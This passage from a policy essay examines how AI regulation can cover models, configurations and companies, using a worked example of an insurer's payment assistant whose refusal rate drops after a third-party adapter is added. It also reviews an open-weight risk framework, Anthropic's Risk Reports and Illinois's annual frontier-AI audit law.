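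Rules about models also have to define what counts as a new model. If every small change counts, developers will face too much paperwork, but a looser definition may miss important changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid this problem by placing the duty on the company. Their sample wording would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. Such a company might have to report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or create a serious risk, whether or not the result was called a new model.

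Somebody still has to judge which decisions are "major", so materiality remains a problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that detecting and measuring new capabilities will stay difficult. But a developer could no longer avoid disclosure by arguing that a powerful new system is only an old model with better software.

This approach can also reveal risks that no single model poses. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass an assessment alone, but the two could be dangerous together. A rule limited to released products would also not have covered most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which were copies of an unreleased research model.

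A company might try to avoid being covered by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that objection.

### One payment, three companies

Suppose the insurer stops training its own flood adapter and buys one from a specialist firm. The base model and the adapter now come from different companies, and the insurer connects them to its payment tool. Each year the assistant receives 1,000 improper requests for £500. The base model alone refuses 98% of them, but with the adapter it refuses only 90%. If staff approve payments in advance, they stop 97% of the improper requests that the assistant accepts.

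| Configuration | Improper requests accepted | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, staff approve payments | 20 | £300 |
| Base model, pays directly | 20 | £10,000 |
| With adapter, staff approve payments | 100 | £1,500 |
| With adapter, pays directly | 100 | £50,000 |

The adapter alone adds £1,200 to the loss and direct payment alone adds £9,700. Together they add £49,700, so £38,800 of the increase comes from combining them. The supplier could truthfully report a refusal rate of 98%, the adapter maker a small loss in the drafting system it designed the adapter for, and the insurer that its payment tool works perfectly.

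| Company | Evidence it holds | What it can stop | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Training records and tests of the base model | Access to a model it hosts, but not weights that others have downloaded | Misleading information, unannounced changes and faults that customers could not reasonably find |
| Adapter maker | Training data and tests of the adapter on a named base | New sales and updates | Faults in the use it sold the adapter for, including a loss of refusals it knew about or should have tested for |
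| Insurer | Tests of the whole configuration, permissions, claims and complaints | Automatic payments, immediately | Wrong decisions and payments, and the choice to let the assistant pay |

The insurer should be the first to answer to its customers, because it chose to enable payments, deals with the customers, and can stop the harm fastest. AI as Normal Technology mentions the "least cost avoider" principle, under which the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply should bear its cost. The insurer could cut the expected loss from £50,000 to £1,500 by making staff approve payments, though it would have to pay for their time.

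It could then try to recover money from the adapter maker if that company had hidden the fall in refusals. The supplier could prevent the harm at lower cost if the base model had a fault that only its training records could reveal. This is an argument about how responsibility should be divided, and the law may divide it differently. Narayanan and Kapoor call responsibility for misuse "extremely messy", and the adapter maker would probably use far less compute than the threshold at which EU law treats a modifier as a provider.

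Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover the supplier if it spent enough, but probably not the other two companies. They also leave aside narrow systems that process insurance claims. But the insurer already has a regulator that supervises it as a company, and that regulator could ask how the insurer approves changes to its assistant.

### Open weights and unknown versions

If the supplier publishes its weights, it may never learn that the adapter or the insurer exists. The adapter maker could merge its adapter into the base, publish the result under a new name and go out of business. If the supplier later found a serious fault, it wouldn't know whom to warn.

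*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapts risk management to open models, but covers only those near the frontier. It comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

Tse and colleagues want developers to assess the versions of a model that others could make, as well as the one they release. Before release, testers should try to remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model for harm, because one skilled team can do this and publish the result for people who couldn't do it themselves. The developer should then judge the release by the most dangerous version the testers can produce. This extends a model-level assessment to many configurations that nobody has built yet. It can't rule out that a better attacker would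 produce a more dangerous version, and it wouldn't predict an ordinary fault such as the insurer's wrong payments.

The developer must also retest the affected parts after a material change to the model's training data, later training, design, tool use or release method. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, Tse and colleagues prefer safeguards that are hard to remove. They consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable, because fine-tuning can't reactivate an ability the model never learned. Some methods for making a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, by contrast, have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. But even with filtering, somebody could still supply the missing information through a document library or a tool.

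The framework sorts releases into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after others modify the model, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer limits or stages the release, for example by giving access to approved researchers first.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in this way. Selected security partners tested it first, and Z.AI published the weights after the safety evaluations. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer has to rely on others to respond. Websites that host models can check who downloads them and monitor known copies, and researchers can sometimes work out which base model a version descends from. A determined person can defeat these tracing methods.

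The framework also compares each release with tools that people can already obtain. An open model that adds little to those tools needs less testing. This seems sensible for one release, but each new model makes the next one look less dangerous by comparison. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can accumulate and recommend periodic reviews of the overall trend.

They leave open who is responsible for harm from a modified version. In the insurer's case, the supplier should not pass on all responsibility by publishing the model. It could still be responsible for failing to test foreseeable modifications before release, while the adapter maker and the insurer were responsible for their own changes. This would do little to help a customer if whoever made the harmful version were anonymous.

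### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Some measures already cover several models together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commits in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these reports cover all its publicly deployed models, as well as models used only internally when Anthropic determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Anthropic (2026) dates its latest update of the policy to 26 May, so these terms may have changed since version 3.0.

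One report on all public models can discuss shared risks that separate reports might miss. An unofficial summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, adds that Anthropic must publish a discussion of any new model "significantly more capable" than those in the previous report. A major release therefore need not wait for the next regular report.

Anthropic still judges which internal models to include in the report and which new models are significantly more capable, so it could leave out an internal model whose risks it underestimates. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full public review by outsiders.

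Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is also limited in purpose, concentrating on catastrophic risks while the company handles other concerns separately. If Anthropic supplied the insurer's base model, its Risk Report would probably not cover £500 payments for flood damage.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits required from 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

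Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law's formal title, a large frontier developer is a company that:

- has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning
- had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe combining a model-based trigger with duties that cover the company's wider practices, as a possible step towards regulating the organisation.

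Each company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. An auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The company must publish the audit report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

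The company has considerable freedom to set its own standard. It must publish a new transparency report before it deploys a "substantially modified" model, but it sets out in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed a weak rule. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, complains that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That seems a fair criticism of the Illinois audit, which tests compliance more directly than adequacy.

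The audit wouldn't cover the insurer's assistant. Its base model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a sixteenth of the threshold. Even if its supplier needed an annual audit because it had trained a larger model, the required framework covers only models above the threshold. A catastrophic risk must also involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The state can impose civil penalties, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the law creates no private right of action, so a customer couldn't sue under it.

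### How a company review can miss a configuration

A review of a whole company can also miss a dangerous configuration within its scope. The fault that made the assistant pay some claims twice affected 16 of the insurer's 864 configurations. A reviewer who chose 30 configurations at random would have about a 57% chance of choosing none with the fault. Even a configuration with the fault might pass if the reviewer ran only a few claims through it.

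Reviewers can do better by examining how the company makes decisions. Suppose the insurer lets any manager switch on the payment tool without new tests. A reviewer who noticed this would find a weakness affecting all 432 configurations that use the tool, without running any of them. But good procedures don't prove that a particular configuration is safe, because staff can follow every step and still use a test that misses a fault.

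### How the three levels could fit together

The levels fit together best if each company passes on its evidence and takes responsibility for the combination it creates. Piorkowski and colleagues recommend that the people who know each part best identify its risks while they still have the necessary information. In the flood case, this would mean:

1. The supplier names the exact snapshot and provides its refusal tests, results and known faults.
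2. The adapter maker runs the same tests with the adapter attached and reports the fall from 98% to 90%.
3. The insurer tests the complete assistant and decides whether it may make payments.
4. Each company tells its direct customers about later changes and faults, and they pass the warning on.

Before it switched on the payment tool, the insurer could have used the second result to predict 100 improper payments a year instead of 20. If a company refused to provide its results, the insurer could run the tests itself or keep automatic payments off. The last step would also let a supplier's warning reach the insurer even if the supplier had never heard of the insurer, as long as every company in the chain still existed. With open weights, the insurer would need to follow the original developer's announcements itself.

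Overlapping duties can create a gap if each company assumes that another has done the testing. Contracts should name one company for each test, and the insurer should not enable a tool until it has seen the result. These contracts couldn't deal with a weakness shared by 1,000 insurers. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Such a body could require developers to report faults in their base models, but an insurance regulator would still need a combined register to see which insurers used those models.
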